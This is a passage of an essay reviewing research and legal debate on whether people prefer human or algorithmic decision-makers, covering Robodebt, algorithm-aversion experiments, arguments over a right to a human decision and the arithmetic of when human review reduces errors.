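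One algorithm's failure can also affect what people think of unrelated systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants about government services such as benefits and policing. Participants generalized more from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm than from one official's failure to another official. The results support the explanation that people see algorithms as more alike than people are.

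Whether it is a mistake to judge one system by another's failure depends on what the systems have in common. Two benefits offices that use the same vendor's software may well share its faults. But the failure of Robodebt's averaging rule is almost no evidence about whether a bank's credit model works. Most applicants don't know what software the bank uses or who built it, so they can't tell whether it shares faults with a system that failed. A cautious applicant might reasonably ask for a human after reading about Robodebt, even if the bank's model is excellent.

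Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed people profiles of loan applicants with assessments of whether the applicants would repay. The researchers attributed the assessments to either a statistical model or a human analyst, and made some of them biased against women. People rated the model as less fair than the analyst even though the assessments were identical, and biased errors tended to widen the gap. They rated a biased analyst about the same as an unbiased model.

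Because the errors were the same, their number and pattern alone cannot explain the difference. Mok and colleagues conclude that people care about who makes the assessment, which supports the values explanation. But participants may also have assumed that a biased model would treat every female applicant the same way, while a biased analyst would affect only some of them. If so, they were still thinking about errors, including ones the experiment did not show them.

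### Officials who follow bad rules

Human officials can repeat mistakes too. They attend the same training, follow the same manuals and often share the same prejudices. In 2015, before Robodebt went online, the department ran a manual version in which staff still used the tax figures to raise a debt if the person did not respond. Putting people back into the process would not have helped if they had to apply the same rule.

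Australia's benefits agency used another unlawful method, income apportionment, for much longer than Robodebt, from the early 1990s until 2020. When people's payslips did not line up with the fortnights for which they reported income, the agency spread their earnings over days they had not worked. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) reports that this produced more than 5.3 million debts and affected almost three million people. That is roughly 100,000 people a year, about the same as Robodebt. It is unclear how much of the work staff did by hand, but the agency used individual payslips instead of matching tax records in bulk.

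Robodebt caused a scandal within months of its full launch, whereas income apportionment continued for almost three decades. The size of the debts may be one reason. Robodebt claimed an average of about A$4,000 per person, while the median apportionment debt was A$330. A sudden surge of large, similar mistakes is easier to notice than small ones made steadily over time. This visibility counts somewhat in favour of automated systems, although Robodebt ran for almost three years after newspapers reported its errors.

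Loan officers may also be less independent than the five-lender example assumes, because they read the same credit reports. Suppose 10% of good applicants have a misleading credit report that makes every officer refuse them, and the officers' other mistakes are independent. Each officer could still wrongly refuse 20% overall, but all five would refuse about 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants. That is half as many as with a shared model, but hundreds of times more than with independent errors.

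To compare people with machines fairly, researchers would have to give the same applications to several loan officers and several lenders' models. To learn who would repay, a lender would have to approve a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. Researchers could then count how many applicants who would repay were refused by every officer and how many by every model, and check whether the mistakes fell on the same groups. Overall error rates would not be enough, because they are identical in both columns of the five-lender table.

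The researchers would also have to measure how long each kind of mistake goes unnoticed, how many people it affects in the meantime, and how hard it is for an affected person to get it corrected. Records make some of this easier to measure for machines. ProPublica could compare thousands of COMPAS scores with later arrests because the county had stored the scores, but judges rarely write down a probability that a defendant will reoffend.

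## Experiments on moral judgement, individual circumstances and respect, 2018–2025

In the forecasting experiments, people bet on exam results or airline statistics, and accuracy was nearly all that mattered. Other researchers have asked about decisions on surgery, parole, insurance and pay, where someone might object to a machine even if its answers are good. These studies come closer to testing the values explanation, but few rule out that participants simply expected the machine to make mistakes.

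### Machines that make life-and-death decisions

In Bigman and Gray's (2018) *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, online participants in the United States and Canada read about either a person or a computer with the power to make a grave decision, then rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5. Each comparison included more than 200 people.

| Decision | Human | Machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
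| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery, and the patient dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery, and the patient recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Missile strike, successful or failed | 3.53 | 1.90 |

In the surgery story, a car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably be paralysed. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. In one experiment Jason dies, and in another he regains control of his body. Ratings were higher for both deciders when he recovered, but people still preferred the doctor. They rated the machine that saved Jason slightly lower than the doctor whose patient died, although the descriptions of the deciders differed a little between the two experiments.

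The outcome of one operation is weak evidence of how often a machine is right, since a reckless decision can turn out well. The last experiment therefore gave participants success rates. When the doctor and the machine both succeeded 75% of the time, 7% of participants chose the machine. When the machine succeeded 95% of the time and the doctor 75%, 72% chose the machine. The first result shows that nearly all participants preferred the doctor when the success rates were equal, but even a faint preference would produce that result. The second is better evidence of how strong the preference is. Most participants would not accept 20 extra failures in every 100 decisions to keep a doctor in charge. The other 28% either would accept them or did not believe the figures.

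Accuracy mattered much less when each participant rated only one decider. All participants read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, but raising the machine's success rate from 75% to 95% did not significantly change how acceptable they found it. They rated the 95% machine 2.63 and the 75% doctor 2.94, a difference just short of statistical significance. Bigman and Gray conclude that people have to compare the two directly before they give much weight to a machine's expertise. But participants were also answering a different question, since someone can believe that a machine should not decide whether to operate on a child and still pick it for Jason if the alternative is a doctor who fails five times as often.

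Bigman and Gray think people object partly because machines lack a complete mind, one that can both think and feel. Participants gave the parole computer 2.73 out of 5 for thinking and planning but 1.20 for feeling, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for a parole board. These ratings accounted statistically for part of the gap in acceptability. This evidence is correlational, and a direct test gave weaker results. When HealthComp spoke expressively and described its own emotions, people credited it with a little more feeling but found it hardly more acceptable. Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine that seems to have feelings unsettles people.

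Clearer evidence came from a story without a machine. Participants found an officer who ordered a missile strike more acceptable if the story described the officer as having a high capacity for emotion (3.24 compared with 2.76). So people seem to want anyone who makes such a decision to be capable of feeling. This is close to Weizenbaum's view that choosing, unlike calculating, draws on compassion.

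Most participants wanted the machine to have some role. Out of 100 people, 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing HealthComp's recommendation, 32 wanted the doctor alone and 4 wanted HealthComp alone. All these stories are about strangers in mortal danger, and Bigman and Gray did not test whether people object less to machines that make decisions with no moral content.

### Paying for someone who can bend the rules

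The doctor differs from HealthComp in many ways. In two laboratory experiments published in 2022, Johanna Jauernig, Matthias Uhl and Gari Walkowitz isolated one of these differences, a human's freedom to depart from a rule, and tested whether people value it.

Paired students spent eight minutes moving on-screen sliders to their midpoints, earning 10 cents for each one they placed correctly. The computer then doubled the earnings of one randomly chosen member of each pair. If that student had placed 20 sliders and the other had placed 5, the pair had €4.50 to share. The money could be divided according to merit, luck or equality, and none of these is obviously correct.

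A separate group of students, the deciders, had already proposed rules for dividing the money, and the computer had drawn one of these rules. Before starting work, each worker could pay 10 cents to choose whether a computer or a human decider would apply it. A computer would apply the rule without exceptions, while a decider would first see what each worker had earned and could then switch to another rule. The workers did not know what the drawn rule was, so they could not base their choice on it.

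Of the 60 workers in the first experiment, 55% paid for the human, 18% paid for the computer, and the rest paid for neither. In the second experiment, the human could still switch rules but would lose a €10 fee by doing so. Only 14% of the 58 workers paid for the human, 19% paid for the computer, and 67% paid for neither.

If people valued human decisions simply because a human makes them, they should have paid for the second decider too, so the result counts against the strong form of the respect argument. It also suggests that people see little point in a reviewer who has no real freedom to change the outcome. But the samples were small, the participants were students at a technical university, and with only €4.50 to divide, few people would feel insulted that a computer did it.

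The workers may not have been paying for moral judgement either. Those who ended up with the free human decider placed about 19 sliders on average, compared with 28 for those who ended up with the computer. The researchers suggest that weaker workers hoped for leniency, which is a self-interested reason to want a human. Hardly any of them got leniency, because only 4 of the 20 deciders who could switch rules for free did so, and all four went back to the rule they had originally proposed.

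### An insurer that adds up consequences

Many people assume that algorithms rigidly pursue a fixed goal. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, call this maximisation, meaning that the algorithm makes whichever decision scores best on some measurable outcome and ignores everything else. The corresponding moral theory is consequentialism, which holds that only consequences make an act right or wrong. Many people reject it because they think some acts, such as breaking a promise, can be wrong even if they lead to better results.

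In the first experiment, 707 people considered one of seven decisions by a health insurer, ranging from whom to send advertisements to whether to cover a prescribed medicine. On a five-point scale, they rated an algorithm 0.83 points more likely than an employee to maximise, with a similar gap for all seven decisions. Another 706 people said whether they would change insurers if theirs started using an algorithm. On a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), the average was 1.81 for advertisements and 3.38 for medicines. The more strongly people connected a decision with their moral convictions, the more willing they were to leave.

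Dietvorst and Bartels ran two further experiments, with about 600 people in total, to test whether people wanted a human for moral decisions only because they feared mistakes more when the stakes were high. They told participants that the person and the algorithm were equally accurate. The decisions included which household should receive shop coupons and which group a helicopter should rescue from a flood. People still leaned further towards the human the more they saw a decision as a moral one. In the second experiment, moral conviction predicted this preference even after the researchers controlled for how important people thought the decision was.

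This is some of the better evidence for the values explanation, but "equally accurate" is hard to interpret here because nobody can check a choice between two stranded groups against a correct answer. Participants may have taken the phrase to mean that both deciders were equally good at pursuing a goal, and still doubted that the algorithm would have the right goal.

In the last experiment, 1,605 people read about an insurer that would have either an employee or an algorithm decide which medicines to cover. Half also read that the insurer would train the employee or algorithm to maximise measurable outcomes. The table gives the average likelihood of changing insurers, on a scale from 1 to 5.

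| | No such training | Trained to maximise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

The training made the employee much less popular but changed opinions of the algorithm only slightly, presumably because people already expected an algorithm to maximise. The gap between the two fell from 0.81 to 0.42, so about half of the objection to the algorithm seems to be to its way of deciding, which people also dislike in a human. An employee who has to follow the insurer's formula would do little for these customers. Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that the other half may remain because people expect a human to keep considering other things despite the training.

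The experiment did not say whose benefit the insurer wanted to maximise, and many participants may have assumed it was the insurer's own. Someone who would let a health service weigh costs and benefits for patients might still leave a company that weighed them for its shareholders, because they object to the company's values rather than to consequentialism.

### Patients who think they are unusual

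People may also worry that a machine will treat them as an average case. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) call this worry uniqueness neglect, the concern that a machine is less able than a doctor to take account of a patient's particular characteristics and circumstances. In their first study, the researchers offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis, compared with 26% when a computer would, although the stated accuracy was the same.

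Longoni and colleagues found that people who considered themselves more unusual resisted medical AI more strongly. The effect of uniqueness neglect disappeared when the researchers described the care as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, and when the machine only supported a doctor's decision.

Researchers disagreed about how much this resistance matters. In three of the experiments, people compared a doctor with a machine that was sometimes more accurate, for services such as skin cancer screening and implanting a pacemaker. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reanalysed the results in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*. People preferred the machine in all six comparisons where it was more accurate, with averages between 4.64 and 5.97 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference. The original article had emphasised, also correctly, that people preferred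 a better machine less strongly than they preferred a better human. In a reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* (2020), Longoni and colleagues agreed that patients weigh their resistance against cost and performance and do not always reject AI.

Concern about uniqueness neglect can be purely a belief about errors, even though it sounds like a complaint about respect. Suppose 10 patients in every 100 are unusual. A program diagnoses 95% of typical patients correctly but only 45% of unusual ones, so it is right 90% of the time overall. A doctor is right 80% of the time with both kinds of patient. A woman who is sure she is unusual should choose the doctor, even if she accepts all these figures.

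If she is unsure, the answer depends on *q*, the probability that she is unusual. The program's chance of diagnosing her correctly is 95 − 50*q* per cent, which falls below the doctor's 80% when *q* is above 0.3. Only 10% of patients are unusual, so someone with no special information should choose the program. But many people overestimate how unusual they are. They would choose the doctor and be misdiagnosed more often, even if they had no moral objection to machines.

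On the values reading, a patient could resent being treated as a type even if the diagnosis is right. The evidence from Longoni and colleagues fits the error-type reading better. Describing the care as personalised removed the effect, even though a machine still provided it. People also didn't seem to mind when the machine would treat somebody else, which is odd if they find being treated by a machine demeaning.

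Research on personnel decisions supports the same reading. In 2020, David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon reported four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a field experiment with 1,654 people in a large organisation. People thought a decision about an employee was less fair when an algorithm made it than when a person made the same decision. They assumed that the algorithm ignored context and qualities that are hard to measure, and so relied on less accurate information.

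This complaint is about the procedure, but it depends on a factual belief that may be false. An employer could answer it by showing that the algorithm did consider, for example, an employee's three months of sick leave. An employee who still objected would need another reason.

### Being heard

One reason people want a human in the loop is that they want to have their say. In 1990, the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave 179 students a task and set them a performance goal. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some could give it only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and a third group had no say. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure was the fairest, but those who spoke too late still thought it was fairer than those who never spoke did.

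People see a procedure as fairer if they can express their views, which psychologists call the voice effect. In the 1990 experiment, a feeling of control over the decision explained only part of the effect. Some of it remained even when speaking could no longer change the goal, which is hard to explain by a wish to prevent mistakes. This suggests that a bank's customers could value a hearing even if the refusal stood, though they would value it more before the decision than in a review afterwards. However, the students spoke to a person, so we can't conclude from the experiment whether typing the same opinion into a form would have worked as well.

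In a 2018 online experiment, Min Kyung Lee compared how people judged algorithms and human managers making four kinds of management decisions. Participants thought an algorithm was as fair and trustworthy as a human manager for assigning and scheduling work, but less so for hiring and evaluating employees. Many said that an algorithm lacks intuition and cannot make subjective judgements, which is a concern about errors. But some also found it dehumanising to be evaluated by a machine, and liked the prospect of recognition from a human manager, which even a correct score from a machine would not give them.

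In the same year, Reuben Binns and colleagues asked people about hypothetical automated decisions, such as those on loans, promotions and car insurance, each with an explanation of how the computer had reached it. One participant objected to "reducing a human being to a percentage". Others disliked the lack of a human touch, or thought it unfair to judge someone by statistics about other people. The last complaint resembles uniqueness neglect, and an explanation can strengthen it by showing people how little information the computer used.

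For *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020) held three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants discussed systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and helping the police. For each system, they chose among three versions, which mostly traded accuracy against explanations or a chance to appeal.

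Many participants worried that errors would affect them personally. When told that a system was 95% accurate, several imagined themselves among the other 5%, and one German participant compared it to poker, where even the best hand can lose. Another feared that if every employer used the same system, someone could send a thousand applications and get the same rejection each time. An American preferred a less accurate system for police work because investigators would not trust it enough to use its results as evidence. But participants often put accuracy first for stroke diagnosis, and a Finn remarked that a good explanation is little comfort to someone "already in a casket".

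Other participants wanted what Woodruff and colleagues call negotiability, which even a perfectly accurate system might not provide. A person who negotiates may accept that the data are right and the rules were followed, but asks the decision-maker to go beyond the rules, perhaps because of a family emergency. A British participant who worked in social housing thought that a chatbot could tell tenants how to pay their rent, but that a human should always deal with those who couldn't pay. The same wish led some workers in the slider experiment to pay for a decider who could change the rule.

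Negotiability fits the values explanation. Two American participants liked that a credit card company might give one answer at eleven o'clock and another at one, because a customer could call again. But this favours people who are persistent, articulate or known to the manager. Dawes's point about hidden victims also applies if leniency for one applicant uses up money or a place that another would have had. The workshops cannot show how common these views are, because the sample was only 60 people and the exercise pushed them to choose between accuracy and other qualities.

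### Do people understand human decisions any better?

Some of what people hope to get from a human may be an illusion. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, asked people how well they understood the way a judge assesses the risk that a defendant will reoffend, a recruiter assesses a video interview, or a radiologist reads a scan. Other participants answered the same question about an algorithm. Half of each group first explained in detail how the human or algorithm made the decision. The table shows participants' average ratings of their understanding, from 1 to 7.

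| Decision-maker | Before explaining | After explaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Risk algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Recruitment algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Diagnostic algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People were at first much more confident that they understood the human than the algorithm, but most of that difference disappeared once they had to explain what the human did. The researchers think that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does it the same way. Asking participants to consider how they differed from a radiologist reduced their illusion of understanding the radiologist. A further experiment linked the illusion to greater trust in human decisions. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*,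 also found that people resist medical AI partly because they overestimate how well they understand doctors.

This weakens one argument for a human in the loop, that a person's reasoning is easier to follow. A loan applicant may never learn why an officer refused, but can still ask the officer questions and put their side. The illusion doesn't explain why students in 1990 valued speaking even when it was too late to affect the decision, or why tenants might want someone who can make an exception.

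In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues showed people dozens of scenarios in which either a human or a machine did the same thing with the same result. People tended to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. They judged machines more harshly when someone was physically hurt, but judged humans more harshly when someone was treated unfairly, mostly because they thought the humans had intended it.

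Bigman and Gray's stories are about surgery, missiles and car crashes, so they may exaggerate how much people would object to a machine that screens job applicants. *How Humans Judge Machines* also gives reason not to treat all moral objections to machines as one attitude. So does *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022), which found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, because they attributed less prejudice to the algorithm. They also gave a company less credit when its algorithm reduced inequality.

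This is compatible with the finding by Mok and colleagues that participants thought biased loan assessments were less fair when they came from a model than from an analyst. People can find a score unfair without being angry at the software. People were also less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination by its algorithm, so a rejected applicant may have good reason to want a human decision-maker whom others will hold responsible.

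### Capability and the need for personal treatment

Across all kinds of tasks, the average preference for a human is small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found an average effect of −0.21 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, someone rating a human will give a higher rating than someone rating an AI about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The same calculation gives 87% for Bigman and Gray's driving experiment. Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance to AI depends strongly on context and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

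A second meta-analysis tried to predict when the preference appears. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues in *Psychological Bulletin*, covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan, where Lu works, coders rated each study on whether people see AI as more capable than humans at the task and whether the task calls for a personal approach. People preferred AI when they saw it as more capable and thought personal treatment unnecessary. Otherwise, they preferred a human.

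This pattern reconciles many of the earlier results. It explains why people followed algorithmic advice about the popularity of songs, and why Lee's participants accepted an algorithm that scheduled shifts but not one that evaluated employees. It also means that when a task seems to call for personal treatment, people prefer a human even if they regard the AI as more capable.

That last finding is weaker evidence for the values explanation than it appears, because an AI can be more capable on average and still be worse for a particular person. The woman who thinks she is an unusual patient would agree that the program is better overall, but would choose the doctor because she expects the program to get her own case wrong. Another patient might choose the doctor because she wants someone to listen to her. Both would count as people who want personal treatment. The coders rated tasks rather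 than each participant's reasons, and the studies also differed in many other ways. To distinguish between the two patients' reasons, researchers have to vary the procedure and the error rate in the same experiment, as several have done since 2021.

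## The dispute over a right to a human decision, 2019–2026

In 2018, the GDPR began to let people in Europe ask for human intervention in automated decisions. Two years later, the law professor Aziz Huq looked for a general justification for a right to a human decision and found none. He wrote about governments rather than companies, partly because governments can jail people or cut off their income, so the case for the right is likely to be strongest there. Other scholars have since disagreed about what officials owe the people they judge. Researchers have also collected evidence on whether human reviewers correct more mistakes than they make.

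### Huq's case against the right

Huq takes a hard case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Nobody noticed the error until one conscientious person looked into the result.

People choose the data and the goal for every algorithmic decision system, so a right to human involvement at some stage would change nothing. Huq therefore takes the right to a human decision to mean that a person must step in after the system has produced a result in a particular case.

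One possible justification for a right to a human decision is accuracy. American courts promise people a process that keeps errors acceptably rare across all cases, not a correct result in each one. For tasks that people and software can both do, Huq finds that software often produces fewer false positives and fewer false negatives. Software errors that fall mainly on one racial group are a serious problem, but officials can spread their errors just as unfairly and make more of them.

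Another justification is that people have an interest in taking part in a decision, even if doing so doesn't change the outcome. Huq doubts that a human decision-maker serves this interest well. A welfare applicant may have to describe their failings to a powerful stranger who ranks them in a few minutes and may dislike them. A machine would spare them that. Some people may hope for mercy, but nobody has a right to it. Huq suspects that the remaining wish for human contact is "little more than an aesthetic preference", which the next generation may not share.

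Taylor had a better reason to want a human, because she knew something that was missing from the system. Huq replies that we have to count everyone who would use the right. That includes the Catherine Taylors, but also the people Huq calls the Elizabeth Taylors, whose claims the machine correctly rejected and who will appeal anyway, some with false stories. A reviewer cannot always tell the two apart. Each wrongly successful appeal also does harm, such as a violent crime by someone released on bail, or the loss of a benefit that another family needed. Huq adds that if a machine regularly lacks an important fact, its designers should add that fact for everybody instead of leaving officials to correct files one at a time.

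Robodebt supports this last point, since tribunals kept cancelling individual debts while the government continued to use the unlawful rule. But it doesn't fully answer Taylor, because a false match in a background check is a mistake about one person, and she is better placed than any designer to notice it. Like the borrower whose file lists a namesake's missed payments, she mainly needs a quick way to correct the record.

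Huq also considers whether machine decisions are wrong in themselves because they lack reasons or treat people as members of a group. Governments often act without giving reasons, for example when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. Software has reasons behind it, which people supplied when they designed it.

The complaint about groups leads to another argument, which Huq illustrates with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. One person believes the screen is blue because they can see it, and another believes it because they know the percentage. If the screen turns out not to be blue, the second person was merely unlucky, but the first person's mistake suggests a problem with their eyesight. Only the first person's evidence depends on the screen's actual color. This matters for punishment, because a threat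 to punish people based on statistics about their group gives them no reason to behave well. It matters less for bail or parole, where officials want to predict what someone will do. On this view, a person has a much stronger claim to individual evidence when the state accuses them of a past act than when it predicts a future one.

Finally, a human in the loop might benefit society, such as by slowing the use of armed drones or limiting the power of organisations that own a lot of data. Huq doubts that individuals appealing their own cases separately can achieve this, and prefers audits and direct limits on that power.

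Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards of performance. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality, although Huq leaves the details for later work. Huq would not use machines where there is too little data, where nobody can define what to predict, or where the decision has an ethical component.

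Huq's exception for ethics could cover a great many decisions. A program can estimate the chance that a defendant will flee, but somebody has to decide how high that chance must be to justify jail. If officials may decide this once, by setting a cut-off, the exception still allows most decisions to be automated. If they have to decide it again for each defendant, the exception restores much of the right to a human decision that Huq rejects.

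### A duty to automate

The law professor Cary Coglianese endorsed Huq's conclusion in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review in 2024. He argues that people should get the better decision, whether it comes from a human or a machine, and expects that some will eventually demand a right to a machine. Some people already seem to like having no human involved. eBay offers an automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers, and people who use it are apparently more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. Someone who waits years for an official to rule on a benefits claim might also welcome an automated decision. But eBay disputes are weak evidence of what people want when they could lose their home or their liberty.

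In *Automation Rights* (2024), the law professor Orly Lobel goes further and proposes a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, when it outperforms people. She finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist on a human most firmly when the stakes are high, even in fields where automation has a good record. Under her proposal, the law would sometimes forbid a human to intervene. There is a precedent in aviation, where airliners may fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is engaged.

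Lobel mainly objects that critics judge AI by its failures without asking how often people fail. She would compare the two on six points: how well they perform now, how many people they can serve, how understandable their decisions are, how easily failures can be traced, how much they are likely to improve, and who is liable. The list is useful for choosing between a bank's software and its loan officers, but it omits whether the applicant got a hearing. A perfect score on all six points would therefore not satisfy an applicant who wanted a hearing.

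Lobel also cites research in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide, and suggests that laws requiring a human encourage such irrational fears. But when Pezzo and Beckstead reanalyzed that kind of experiment, they found that patients on average preferred the machine whenever it was more accurate. The public may therefore need less correcting than Lobel thinks.

### Judges who could be judged

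In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson had already defended human judgment on grounds other than accuracy. They accept that people can still catch some disastrous machine errors, but expect this reason for human involvement to weaken as the technology improves. They argue instead that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be open to judgment, a principle they call role-reversibility.

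Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could one day be on trial with that neighbour on the jury. Jurors who know this have a reason to take the decision seriously, and the defendant can see the verdict as a judgment by fellow citizens rather than one imposed by a higher authority. A computer can never stand trial, so it cannot trade places with the defendant in this way, however accurate its predictions are.

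The argument is weaker outside jury trials. A wealthy judge is unlikely ever to need housing assistance, and a government that took role-reversibility seriously might have to replace many human officials too. A bank employee who reviews loans probably applies for credit sometimes, but it is hard to see why a lender should owe its customers the kind of equality that citizens owe each other. The argument also doesn't support having a reviewer who approves whatever the software recommends, because that person is not judging anyone.

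The philosopher John Tasioulas argues in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023) that debates about AI judges have concentrated on whether their rulings would be legally correct and have neglected how a court reaches a ruling. He thinks a court should be able to explain its decision, someone should be able to answer for it, and there should be some reciprocity between the judge and the judged. He treats the loss of these features as a drawback that might be acceptable in a small claims court with a five-year backlog but not in a murder trial.

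Huq's point that designers put their reasons into the software in advance is a partial reply. A designer can explain why missed payments count against an applicant and take responsibility for that rule. But the designer has never considered this applicant, and so cannot claim to have heard the applicant out and still think the answer is no.

Huq would have to give up the premise that a procedure must be justified by its effects across the whole population to accept a right to a human decision on these grounds. He comes close to recognising this in a footnote about the legal theorist T. R. S. Allan, who holds that the law's moral claim to a citizen's allegiance rests on the citizen taking part as an equal. Huq grants that legal examples probably cannot refute this claim and says only that he does not find it compelling.

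To accept Huq's conclusion, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would have to give up the premise that equality limits who may judge, not only how well they judge. Tasioulas would have to decide that a designer's general answer is good enough, or that answerability is rarely worth what must be given up for it. They could all consistently refuse, whatever the error rates. But people who defend the right on these grounds should not also promise fewer mistakes unless they have evidence for it. If human judges detain more harmless people than a program would, defenders have to say that role-reversibility is worth those extra detentions.

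### Five causes of aversion

In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), the law professor Cass Sunstein and Jared Gaffe name five main causes of people's resistance to algorithms. These causes fit the three explanations only roughly.

| Cause | Closest explanation | Complication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desire for agency | None of the three | People want to choose for themselves, not to have an official choose for them |
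| Moral or emotional reaction | Values | It may hide a belief that the algorithm ignores something relevant |
| Belief that human experts have unique knowledge | Error-rate | It is error-type if the knowledge concerns unusual cases |
| Ignorance of why algorithms perform well | Error-rate | Information might remove it |
| Less forgiveness for algorithms than for people | Error-type | People may react differently to the very same mistake |

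The desire for agency explains why someone plans their own holiday or ignores a satnav. Sunstein and Gaffe point out that this desire concerns whether to decide for oneself or let an algorithm decide, so it gives a loan applicant no direct reason to prefer the bank's employee to its software.

People's greater willingness to forgive humans than programs is the hardest cause to classify. Someone may give up on a program after one mistake because they expected it to be perfect, which is a belief about its error rate. Or they may forgive a doctor because the doctor is sorry, which has more to do with values. Researchers cannot distinguish these reasons just by counting how many people abandon the adviser.

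Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that good data on accuracy could weaken even moral objections. They especially worry about what other researchers call a "tragedy of algorithm aversion", in which people resist algorithms most in grave decisions, where extra mistakes do the most harm. But a person who gives way when told that an algorithm would save many lives may still think a human ought to decide, and think that the lives matter more, so their objection was not necessarily about errors.

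### When review reduces errors

A human reviewer can correct many of a machine's mistakes and still make the decisions less accurate overall. Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer looks at every case and corrects 40 of the mistakes, but also overturns 5% of the 900 correct decisions, creating 45 new mistakes. With the 60 original mistakes that remain, the total is now 105, five more than without the reviewer.

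Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

In other words, more than half of the decisions the reviewer overturns need to have been wrong. In the example, only 40 out of 85 were. This condition becomes harder to meet as the machine gets better, because there are fewer mistakes to find and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake. In the table, only the machine changes, while the reviewer's *c* stays at 40% and *f* at 5%.

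| Machine's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 80 | 40 | 160 |
| 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 50 | 20 | about 48 | about 78 |

This reviewer helps whenever the machine is wrong in more than *f* / (*c* + *f*) of cases, or one in nine. So it makes sense to send reviewers the cases the machine is most likely to get wrong. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 decisions are refusals, and 60 of the machine's 100 mistakes are among them. If the reviewer sees only the refusals, they correct 24 mistakes and create 12, and the total falls from 100 to 88.

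Review on request could do the same if the people with good cases were the ones who appealed. Huq doubts that they are, and suspects that who appeals depends more on money, education and social class. If half of the 240 people the machine rightly refused appeal, but only a fifth of the 60 it wrongly refused, the reviewer sees 120 correct decisions and 12 mistakes, then corrects about five of the mistakes and makes six new ones.

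A simple count also treats all mistakes as equal. In the last example, review gives housing assistance to about five families who were wrongly denied it and six who don't qualify. Someone who thinks leaving a family homeless is much worse than housing an ineligible one would still want the reviewer. This is an error-type reason for review, and it can hold even when the total number of errors rises. Huq would reply that an ineligible family may take the place of an eligible one, which is true if the number of places is fixed.

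### What reviewers do in practice

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for human input to be "meaningful". Almost none of them cited evidence that human oversight works, and the documents that mentioned research usually expressed doubts.

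Green concludes that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and fail in two opposite ways. One is automation bias, in which a reviewer may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or may follow its advice against plain evidence. Training reduces this bias but does not remove it. London police officers checking matches from live facial recognition cameras believed them about three times as often as the matches were correct.

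Automation bias makes *c* small. If a reviewer accepts everything, *c* and *f* are both zero and the review changes nothing. Reviewers can also overrule good advice, which makes *f* large. Judges in several parts of the United States have often detained defendants whom a risk score recommended releasing. Some were also harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score, so racial gaps in detention grew after courts introduced the scores. Lobel claims that such scores reduce racial bias overall. Both claims could be true if the scores are less biased than the judges who decide when to ignore them, in which case the judges' overrides would be widening the gaps.

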